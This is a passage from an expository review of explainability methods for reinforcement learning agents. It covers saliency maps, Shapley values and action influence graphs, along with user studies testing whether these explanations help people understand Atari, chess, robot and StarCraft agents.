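where a_i is the neuron's activation, w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance that neuron j already has. If two neurons contributed 4 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 9, they receive 6 and 3. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the output.

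In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) chose LRP as their main method because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it doesn't need the many forward passes that perturbation does. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object and average it over a fixed set of frames, which gives a short profile of each agent instead of thousands of heat maps. At the end of training on Breakout, a game where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, two value-based algorithms had about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, while two policy-based algorithms had about 20%. The method requires labelled objects and frames that show all of them without overlap. Summing over pixels can also favour large objects, which is partly why Beylier and colleagues compare agents on the same frames and repeat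 their main analyses with gradients and perturbation.

### Attention built into the agent

Researchers can also design a network that produces a map as part of its normal operation. The agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) sees the game through an *attention* bottleneck. At each step, the network produces queries, weights every location in the frame by how well it matches them, and passes on only the weighted sum. These weights form the map, which shows both where the agent looks and what kind of content it looks for. The agent's Atari scores were competitive with those of the best models of the time.

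Adding a bottleneck could lower an agent's performance. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added a small attention module to a standard agent and found that it played about as well as before. A second design gave more accurate maps but scored slightly lower. Neither approach can explain an agent already trained without such a module. The attention weights show only how much of each location passes through the bottleneck. Later layers may ignore some of it, so a bright area on the map may not have affected the action.

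### Maps for the action and maps for the situation

Greydanus and colleagues' agents have two outputs, a policy and an estimate V of the total future reward from the current state. They make a second map for the estimate with the same blur:

S_V(i, j) = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]²

The two maps can differ at the same moment. In Space Invaders, the action map marked an alien when the agent was about to aim at it, and the value map marked it later, once the agent had fired and a reward was close. In Breakout, the value map showed little until the agent began to tunnel through the left side of the wall, then stayed bright there until the tunnel was finished.

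A value-based agent has no separate estimate of the situation, because each Q-value combines the two:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The Q-value combines this advantage with the value of the state itself, so a map of the Q-value mixes reasons for the action with signs that the game is going well. For example, the score display in an Atari game shows how the game is going but is of little use in deciding whether to move left or right. Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score display, while the other methods they tested regularly did.

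In the three-action example, the value of the state is the highest Q-value, so a value map would give C a score of 2, A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0. That order is wrong for explaining why the agent chose action 1, but it would help someone who wants to know why the agent expects to do well. If the agent's reward is decomposed into types, researchers can also make a separate map for each one.

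### Inputs that are not pictures

A motorway agent may receive a list of positions and speeds instead of an image. Gradients, perturbation and LRP all work on such lists and give each number a relevance score, shown as a bar. Beylier and colleagues used LRP on a simulated human arm with 26 muscles that had to press one of four buttons. The agent received both images and readings from its joints and muscles. When the buttons were in fixed places, it relied more on these readings than on the images. When agents were trained with buttons that moved at random, LRP assigned significantly more relevance to the buttons in the image.

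*Shapley values* deal with the problem of features that can replace each other. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint result fairly among the players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. If all three support a law, any one of them can withdraw and it still passes. A method that removes one party at a time would give all three a score of zero. The Shapley value instead considers every possible coalition C that party i could join:

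φ_i = Σ_{C⊆F∖{i}} [|C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

F is the set of all players and v(C) is what a coalition achieves. The factor in front weights each coalition by how often it would form if the players joined in random order. Here each party gets one third, since any two of them make a majority. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a set of fairness conditions, including that the scores add up to the full result and that players who always contribute equally receive equal scores.

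To apply this to an agent, Beechey and colleagues treat the features of the state as players. To hide a feature, they average the policy's action probabilities over the states the agent visits that match the current one in all visible features. For instance, if the hidden feature is the slower vehicle's speed, they would average over visited states that differ only in that speed. Unlike blurring or deletion, this doesn't give the network impossible inputs.

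Beechey and colleagues argue that a feature can affect three things that should be kept separate: the probability of an action, the reward the agent actually collects, and the reward that someone predicts. To measure the effect on collected reward, features are hidden from the agent only while it chooses its action in the state being explained, and it then continues as normal. The same researchers introduced this idea in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). As Rachum and colleagues point out, it measures only how useful a feature is for making the decision. For example, a headwind that slows a car equally in every lane could greatly reduce the reward and still score zero.

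The number of coalitions (subsets of features) doubles with each added feature, so 36 features give about 69 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains one network to estimate the results when features are hidden and another to output the Shapley values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features, the estimates were close to the exact values. With 36 features, training also stabilized after roughly two million updates in total, but computing exact values is infeasible at that size, so nobody can check the accuracy of the estimates.

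Their example from the large game shows why that matters. The agent has to find a four-letter code. Its second, third and fourth guesses have revealed that the code contains one B and three Cs, with the B in third or fourth place. Beechey and Şimşek call the first guess redundant because its score is close to zero. However, the clue from that guess shows that the third letter is a C, so the B must be fourth. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the approximation is perhaps wrong, or whether the agent's habits perhaps make that clue predictable from its later guesses.

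### Robot policies that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot using camera images, a written instruction and, often, readings of the robot's position. Many such models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they are not always reinforcement learning agents, but the same kinds of saliency map can explain their actions. Researchers used gradients and attention to compute these maps for several such models in autumn 2026.

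Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) present the most detailed method in *GRAF-VLA*. They tested it on Evo-1, a fairly small model built on a vision-language network of about one billion parameters. Evo-1 plans 50 movements at a time by refining random noise in 32 steps, whereas most attention-based explanation methods are designed for networks that run only once. GRAF-VLA adds up the squared outputs of all 32 steps and runs a single backward pass from the total. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive products, and combines them across layers and steps. This produces a 16-by-16 heat map for each camera, plus a score for each word of the instruction and for each of eight numbers that describe the robot's state.

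When the robot had to turn a faucet clockwise, the word "faucet" scored highest at the start and "clockwise" later on, while the bright area of the image moved to the gripper and the handle. Some corners of the image were also bright for no visible reason. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of image transformers to store information about the whole picture in patches that contain little information themselves. A user would have to know this to read the map correctly. In one check, hiding the top-ranked tenth of the image cut the robot's success rate to 19%, compared with 66% for a random tenth. On a second set of tasks, however, a simpler average of attention weights was better at finding the critical patches.

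GRAF-VLA explains the size of the model's output, so it shows what influences the movement as a whole but doesn't compare that movement with an alternative. SARFA can't simply provide that comparison, because a robot arm has no short list of possible actions.

Other papers use maps mainly to show that a change to the model worked. *STAR* (2026) computes the gradient of the predicted action with respect to the pixels. In the unmodified model, the gradients were often weak on the object the robot was meant to handle, or spread over the robot and the background. The modification concentrated them on the object. *A³-VLA* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the attention maps of two existing robot policies, π0 and π0.5. *ActGaze* (2026) uses counterfactual changes to the image to train an extra module that predicts which image patches matter. It then uses these predictions to guide the robot.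 A map centred on the right object is encouraging, but people already expect to see one, and a model can respond to the right object and still handle it badly.

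## Tests of saliency maps on agents and on people

Researchers test whether a saliency map is faithful by altering the game or the network and observing the agent. They test whether it is useful by asking people questions about an agent, with and without maps. A map can pass one kind of test and fail the other, because people may not understand an accurate map and may find an inaccurate one convincing.

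### Changing the game to test a claim

Atrey and colleagues first searched 90 papers for conclusions that researchers had drawn from saliency maps, and found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 of them. In every claim, the researchers took a bright area as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. They had backed up only three of the claims with further evidence.

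Some of the claims would be hard to test. One paper on the submarine game Seaquest reported that the agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this. Other claims would have been easy to test. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from maps of Pong that their agent had adapted too closely to one computer opponent, but they reported no games against a different one. In one of the three exceptions, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorized its routes, so they put an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it.

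Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in each claim which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognize, and how it behaves as a result. An experimenter can then change the game and check whether saliency and behaviour respond as the claim implies. They made their own changes in Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. Toybox draws each altered frame, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring produces. They tested three claims, each with gradient, blur and object-removal maps.

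The best-known claim is that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. Strong agents tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and observers inferred the aim because the tunnel is bright on the agents' saliency maps. If they are right, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle's position on the right might have explained the difference, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the bright area still didn't follow the tunnel. The experiment counts against the claim that the agent recognizes a tunnel wherever one appears, though the agent may well aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

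In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score as a guide to a route it had memorized. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score for the whole game, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or kept replacing it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early. The score's brightness hardly changed, so the same map was compatible with quite different behaviour.

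For the object-removal maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although their appendix shows three of the four as significant. The relationship is weak either way, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The maps still correctly showed that the agent relied on the score, since changing the score harmed the agent, but they couldn't show how the agent used it.

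The third claim was that enemies in Amidar are brighter on the maps when they are close, because the agent has learned to look out for nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-removal maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness. In the blur maps, all five enemies tended to be brighter when closer (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32). But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the relationship disappeared for four and was very weak for the fifth. Someone watching the blur maps could therefore have misjudged the cause of a real tendency.

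This is why Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps exploratory, because the maps can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way when their weaker Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts. The maps showed that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts at all, which led the researchers to look at the rewards. They noticed that an agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it had little reason to learn to stay away, which likely explains the behavior.

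The experiments cover two simple games and one learning algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues chose which claims to test after watching the agents play. The experiments show how a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often.

### Testing the maps instead of the claims

Huber and colleagues object that when a claim based on a saliency map fails the test used by Atrey and colleagues, either the map was inaccurate or the person misread it. Their own benchmark tests the maps without human interpretation. They compared five perturbation methods (occlusion, blurring, RISE, LIME and SARFA) on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game.

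Huber and colleagues' first test, a *sanity check*, replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. The agent then no longer chooses actions for the reasons it learned, so its saliency map should change. The maps from the blurring method changed surprisingly little when the output layer was randomized. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Huber and colleagues then scored each patch by its effect on the chosen action instead of on all actions together, and the maps depended much more on what the network had learned. The problem was therefore the scoring formula and not the blur. LIME maps also kept much of their outline, probably because LIME's segments don't depend on the network.

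The second test, an *insertion metric*, starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those that the map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the agent's output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which they estimated as the Q-value minus the average over all actions. They covered the frames either in black or with random noise. These are the average areas for Pac-Man, where higher is better within each column:

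| Map | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, noise cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion is better at finding what affects the expected reward, and SARFA at finding what favours the chosen action. In Breakout, however, LIME did best on most measures.

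A high score in the table may mean only that the method and the test hide pixels in a similar way. Occlusion with black patches scores almost six times as high as a random map when the cover is black, but lower than a random map when the cover is noise. With grey patches the result is reversed. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map had a higher advantage score under noise than every method in the main comparison, though grey occlusion and blurred SARFA beat it in a follow-up. Huber and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on the same metric.

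Puri and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing maps with human judgement. Three strong chess players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than maps from the older methods did. However, Huber and colleagues point out that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning. A faithful map would score badly if the agent had an odd reason for a good move.

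### Tracking attention during training

Beylier and colleagues accept much of the criticism by Atrey and colleagues and try to add the missing experiments to their method. They compute their object profiles on the same frames throughout training, so any change must come from the network and not from an object's size, colour or edges. They also compare agents trained under different conditions and check whether differences in the profiles accompany differences in behaviour.

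The clearest check was in Breakout, where two value-based algorithms relied heavily on the bricks and two policy-based algorithms did not. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks for ten agents of each type. The value-based agents lost nearly all their reward, while the policy-based agents played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any agent. One of the value-based algorithms had about the same final score as the policy-based ones, so its score alone would not have revealed the weakness.

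Beylier and colleagues also trained agents on three versions of Pong: the ordinary game, one with a second ball that had no effect on the reward, and one that rewarded the agent for hitting the second ball. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance in their profile, even after the researchers swapped the colours. Agents trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went for it, and their profiles had shown some attention to it.

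This comes close to reading an agent's preferences from its saliency maps, but the agent could just as well be trying to avoid a bright ball. Beylier and colleagues needed the trials to show that the agents were pursuing the ball. Their profiles also leave out relations between objects, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

The evidence from the simulated arm is weaker. Agents trained with moving buttons relied more on the images than agents trained with fixed buttons. Beylier and colleagues take this as a sign that the fixed-button agents had overfitted to the readings from their joints and muscles. But the moving-button agents learned the task badly, with an average reward of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the fixed-button agents, so their attention may have differed partly because they were less competent. A more direct test of overfitting would be to move the buttons for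 agents trained with fixed ones.

This is the best reply so far to Atrey and colleagues, and it shows that saliency maps can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the score. It also supports their main point, since the results are convincing only where the researchers followed up the maps with an experiment.

### Asking people what the agent relies on

If saliency maps help people at all, they should help with questions about the agent's input. Greydanus and colleagues tested this with two agents that learned Breakout by imitating an expert agent. One agent could see the expert's next action in a few *hint pixels* at the top of the frame. For the other, those pixels were random, so it had to watch the game. Both played at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

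They showed videos of both agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students then saw the same videos with saliency maps and answered again:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the hints | 15 | 8 |
| The normal agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Before seeing the saliency maps, 21 students said the first agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions. After seeing them, 21 named the hint pixels. Many explained that they had changed their minds because the agent was watching "the green dots".

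The experiment had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so some of the change could come from a second viewing or from the suggestion that the new information should matter. Neither effect seems likely to explain why two thirds of the students named the hint pixels. The fault was unusually easy to see on a saliency map because the hint pixels were separate from everything else in the game. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the normal agent.

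*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment with separate groups. In it, 134 people recruited online watched video summaries of three Pac-Man agents. One agent was trained on the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. Each summary contained five clips, selected either at random or with a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar scenes. Half the participants also saw LRP saliency maps, overlaid on the video in green.

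Participants described each agent's strategy in their own words, and an independent coder classified the answers. Among those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips, the average description score was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from participants who noticed that the agents relied on the area immediately around Pac-Man. Anderson and colleagues had found a similarly uncertain benefit of maps for descriptions in their four-group study (p = 0.086).

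Saliency maps gave no such benefit on a simpler question, which asked participants to pick up to three objects they thought were most important to the agent's strategy. With the HIGHLIGHTS clips, maps made almost no difference to the average score (2.50 without, 2.55 with). With random clips, maps lowered the average from 1.50 to 0.73. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, so their result (p = 0.965) appears as no effect, but a p-value that high means a test for harm would probably have been significant.

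This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that maps help people identify an agent's inputs, because the question mixed inputs with goals. For the power-pill agent, the correct answers were the power pill, which was its goal, and Pac-Man, which was its main source of information. People could already tell from the game that Pac-Man was important, so choosing it from a list showed little about whether they had understood the map.

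### Asking which agent is better and what it wants

The same participants then saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. The correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score. Each person made three choices, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Clips | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 70% | 71% |

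Saliency maps improved results for random clips, but the improvement just missed significance (p = 0.062). For HIGHLIGHTS clips, they made practically no improvement (p = 0.307). Selecting better clips had a larger effect than adding maps. Maps may partly compensate for uninformative clips by giving viewers something to judge when little is happening. This explanation is less likely, however, because participants rarely mentioned the green highlighting when they explained their choices.

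Clip selection also mattered more than saliency maps for recognizing the agents' goals. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips identified the goals more often than those who saw random clips. A clip of Pac-Man racing after blue ghosts makes the goal fairly obvious, whereas a green patch over a ghost could mean that Pac-Man is chasing it or running away. In a later study of goal identification by Towers and colleagues, people who saw SARFA maps were right only 22.5% of the time, which also suggests that saliency maps do little to reveal goals.

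### Asking what the agent will do next

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* tested whether people could match saliency maps to gameplay before it tested predictions. Forty participants watched five-second clips of Pac-Man. After each clip they saw three frames of an object saliency map and judged whether the frames came from that clip. In half the trials, the frames came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They improved from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten. So the maps contained usable information, but people found it hard to extract.

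In the prediction task, half of the participants saw saliency maps and half saw screenshots. Those with saliency maps predicted Pac-Man's next direction correctly 58.0% of the time, not significantly more often than those with screenshots (56.5%).

The averages hide large differences between scenes. In one scene, Pac-Man was moving down and could either continue towards some pellets or turn left towards a cherry. Three quarters of the people with screenshots expected it to go for the cherry, as a human player might. The pellets were dark on the maps, which meant they were influential, and 60% of the people with maps correctly predicted that Pac-Man would continue down. People with maps also did better in one other scene, and people with screenshots did better in another. But with ten scenes, some differences of this size will arise by chance, and none of the three would remain significant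 after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

The maps replaced the screenshots in this experiment, so the people who saw them couldn't see the walls or identify the objects clearly. Iyer and colleagues interpret the equal scores as a sign that both displays are valuable. That is reasonable, but only a group that saw both together could show whether a map adds anything to the screenshot.

A test with chess puzzles had a much better result. Puri and colleagues asked 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 to solve 15 puzzles of about that difficulty. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with a map from one of three methods: SARFA, the score by Greydanus and colleagues, which measures the change across all moves, or the score by Iyer and colleagues, which measures the drop in the chosen move's Q-value.

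| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Change across all moves | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Drop in the chosen Q-value | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Puri and colleagues write that the maps in the last row were marginally better than no map. This contradicts their own figures, so the row may contain an error. They don't report significance tests for any of the differences. They observed that the maps based on all moves often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the tactic.

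The maps explained Stockfish's moves, so a player who solved a puzzle had in effect predicted what the agent would do. This suggests that maps can help people predict actions, although the SARFA maps also gave hints by marking the pieces involved in the winning move. An experienced player can often work out a move from those pieces, whereas in Pac-Man, knowing that the nearest pellets matter leaves several directions open. The players were also looking for the best move, not trying to understand Stockfish. An agent that plays strangely would be a harder test, because the player's own knowledge of chess would be less useful.

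### Where the pattern is uncertain

Taken at face value, these experiments suggest that saliency maps help people see which inputs an agent relies on, but help much less with working out its goals or predicting its next action. This is plausible because a map shows neither future rewards nor what an action leads to.

The comparison between tasks is still loose. The hint-pixel experiment had the clearest success but the weakest design of the four, with few participants and no control group. It also used blur maps, while the Pac-Man experiments used object-removal and LRP maps, and participants across the experiments ranged from students to online workers. Only the experiment by Huber, Weitz and colleagues gave the same maps of the same agent to people with different tasks, and there the advantage for questions about input was small and appeared only in the written descriptions.

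The type of fault may matter as much as the type of question. When an agent relies on hint pixels it should ignore, a single bright spot in the wrong place reveals the fault. The Amidar agent's use of the score is similar, and a viewer could reasonably become suspicious of it. A map is less helpful when the agent attends to the right objects but handles them badly, because nothing on the map looks out of place.

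### The heat map or the information in it

Weak results in tests with people could mean that saliency maps contain too little of the information people need or that heat maps present it poorly, and there is evidence for both.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues favour the second explanation for much of what they found. On average, participants mentioned the highlighting in fewer than one of the three explanations they gave for their answers about strategy. Some complained that the green areas were hard to see or took time to learn. The maps also changed as the video played, although the researchers had smoothed the transitions and let people pause. In pilot studies, some people mistook widely spread attention for a sign of a good agent, because the agent seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. People who knew about reinforcement learning or deep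 learning found the maps easier to interpret. Participants' improvement during Iyer and colleagues' matching task also suggests that practice helps.

But better presentation can't add information that the map lacks. A sanity check on the LRP maps in the Pac-Man study showed that they reflected what the network had learned but hardly depended on which action they were supposed to explain. A participant who wanted to know why Pac-Man went left instead of right would have seen much the same map for either direction. The chess study gives stronger evidence that content matters. All its maps highlighted pieces on a board, yet the share of puzzles solved ranged from 25% to 72% depending on how the researchers had calculated the saliency scores. The players evidently used the maps, and with some maps they did worse than with none.

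The object profiles by Beylier and colleagues suggest that a simpler format could make the same information easier to use. A statement that an agent relies mostly on the bricks is easier to act on than a series of heat maps. So far only researchers have used these profiles, and they knew what to test next.

To separate the effects of format and content, an experiment would have to present the same saliency scores in several ways, such as a heat map, a ranked list of objects and a sentence, and ask every participant the same questions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues planned to add written explanations to their maps and to show a map only when a user asks for one. Their participants had to follow the game and the highlighting at the same time, so showing fewer maps might help even if the maps stay the same.

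## Action influence graphs: explaining an action by what it causes

Madumal and colleagues designed action influence graphs to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about an action by tracing its effects, step by step, to the reward. Saliency maps don't show these effects.

### Structural causal models

The method extends the *structural causal model*, a set of variables together with equations for how some of them determine others. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the follow-up by the same researchers, illustrates the idea with a robot that fetches coffee. Six yes-or-no variables describe the situation: whether it is raining, whether the robot is wet, has an umbrella, has coffee and is with the user, and whether the user has coffee. Rain is an *exogenous* variable, because nothing in the model affects it. The other five are *endogenous*, because the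 robot's actions can change them. One of the equations is

user has coffee = (robot has coffee) AND (robot is with the user)

More generally, the equation for a variable V_i has the form

V_i = f_i(Pa_i, U_i)

where Pa_i stands for its direct causes, or parents, and U_i for influences from outside the model. An arrow from each parent to the variable turns the equations into a causal graph.

Unlike a correlation, an arrow has a direction. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference using an *intervention*, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value, ignores the equation that normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. A wet robot suggests that it is raining, but if someone empties a bucket of water over the robot, its wetness is no longer evidence about the weather.

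A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened, so the calculation must hold that case's outside influences fixed. Suppose an equation predicts a crop weight of 5 kilograms at today's humidity, but the crop weighs 6. The extra kilogram must come from something the equation leaves out, such as good soil. If the equation predicts 3 kilograms in drier air, this crop would have weighed 4, assuming the soil's effect adds to the prediction.

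In this framework, an explanation consists of the causes that the listener doesn't know yet. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. A listener who knows the person's address needs to hear about the particles that the incinerator releases, while one who knows about the particles needs only the address. Madumal and colleagues avoid having to work out what each user knows by assuming that they have no information about the user, so everyone gets the same answer.

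### Attaching actions to the arrows

An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each endogenous variable. In an *action influence model*, a variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. The equation F_{X.A} gives the effect of action A on variable X. In the graph, each arrow corresponds to an action, and every chain of arrows ends at a reward variable.

Madumal and colleagues' main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train a soldier called a marine, or attack. It needs barracks to train marines, and the number of supply depots limits how many it can have. It earns reward for destroying enemy units and buildings. One chain through the graph is

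workers → (build supply depot) → supply depots → (train marine) → army units → (attack) → destroyed units and buildings

The equation for army units takes the numbers of supply depots and barracks as inputs, but it applies only when the agent trains a marine.

A person has to supply the graph, including the variables, the arrows and the action on each arrow. A program then estimates the equations by regression while the agent learns to play. It stores the state, action, reward and next state at every step, draws random batches from this record, and uses each stored step to adjust only the equations for the action the agent took. For example, if the agent built a supply depot, the program updates the equation F_{S.A_s}(W), which predicts the number of supply depots S from the number of workers W.

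These equations are much cruder than a simulator of the game. Madumal and colleagues consider them good enough for explanations and argue that people can specify the direction of causation fairly easily and check it against the data.

### One supply depot or three

In the worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and it builds another supply depot. To answer "why?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes directly and follows the arrows until it reaches the reward variables. The complete answer lists every variable along the way: supply depots, army units, and destroyed units and buildings.

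Long chains would overwhelm a user, so Madumal and colleagues define a *minimally complete explanation*. It gives the variable that the action changes directly as the immediate reason, and the reward variables and the variables just before them as the goal, leaving out anything in between. They include the goal because psychologists have found that goals matter most when people explain actions. In this example, the chain is short enough that the minimal and complete explanations are the same.

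The answer to "why not build barracks?" requires a second chain. Barracks also lead to army units and from there to destroyed units and buildings. The program uses the equations to estimate the conditions in which building barracks would have been the best choice, and compares them with the actual state:

| Variable | Actual state | Best conditions for barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
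| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

The explanation keeps only the difference between having one supply depot and having three. A template turns this difference into a sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

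The sentence omits both the 1 and the 3, so a user doesn't learn how far the agent is from the point where it would build barracks. It also omits the army units that connect a supply depot to a destroyed building. Participants in the user study could see that connection in the relevant part of the graph, which was shown beside the text.

The example also doesn't quite follow the formal definition. Under that definition, the program keeps the current values of the variables that lead to the alternative action and recalculates only those that come after it. The changes should therefore begin with the barracks, but the table shows a change only in the supply depots. The 3 probably comes from the equation for supply depots, which predicts their number from the 12 workers. If so, "optimal" here means roughly what the agent usually had at that stage in its recorded play, even if it played badly.

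### Predicting the next action from the equations

Before showing the graphs to people, Madumal and colleagues checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. For each equation, they calculated the gap between its variable's current value and its next value. They then predicted the action whose equation had the largest gap. In the example, the gap for supply depots is 3 − 1 = 2, so the prediction is another supply depot unless another variable has a larger gap.

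They tried three kinds of regression in six environments. The figures are the percentage of actions predicted correctly:

| Environment | State variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
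| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

The model did best on StarCraft, which Madumal and colleagues attribute to the game's clear causal structure. It did worst on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, because it handles the robot's continuous actions poorly. Linear regression was usually sufficient for fitting the equations, which took a fraction of a second.

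The StarCraft result is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the paper doesn't compare it with always predicting the agent's most common action. The method also compares raw differences, so a variable with large values, such as army size, may outweigh one with small values. In LunarLander and MountainCar, the equations mispredicted more than a quarter of the agent's actions, so explanations based on them would often describe an action the agent didn't take.

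### The study of 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. All participants first learned to recognize the agent's actions, then watched five 15-second clips of it playing. Those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action, as many times as they liked. Everyone then watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four of these clips involved a causal chain from the earlier explanations, but with different numbers. The other four required participants to combine chains from several explanations.

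A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing, for a maximum of 16.

| Group | What participants saw besides the clips | Mean score | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | A text answer and the relevant part of the graph | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal graph | The same, with the agent's smaller, basic actions added | 10.20 | 63% |
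| Relevant variables | A statement of which variable an action was likely to increase, with a graph of states and actions | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | Nothing | 8.53 | 53% |

Giving a point for "I don't know" inflates the scores. A person who gave that answer every time would score 8, almost as much as the group without explanations. The point could also have distorted the comparison if one group had been more cautious than the others. Madumal and colleagues therefore scored the answers again with no points for "I don't know". No group's mean fell by more than 0.10, so participants evidently almost never chose it. The percentages in the table come from this second scoring.

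A test across all four groups found a significant difference (p = 0.003). In pairwise comparisons, people with causal graphs scored 2.40 points more than people with no explanation (p = 0.006) and 1.97 more than people with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its table has them in the right order. The detailed graphs didn't do significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097) or relevant variables (p = 0.316), and didn't differ significantly from the simpler graphs (p = 0.735). There is therefore no sign that the extra detail helped, and it may have hurt scores.

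The advantage over relevant variables is also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points, or from almost nothing to nearly two more correct predictions out of eight. The lowest scores are hard to interpret. Participants chose from three options, and if one was "I don't know", guessing between the other two would be right half the time. The group without explanations would then have learned almost nothing from watching the agent.

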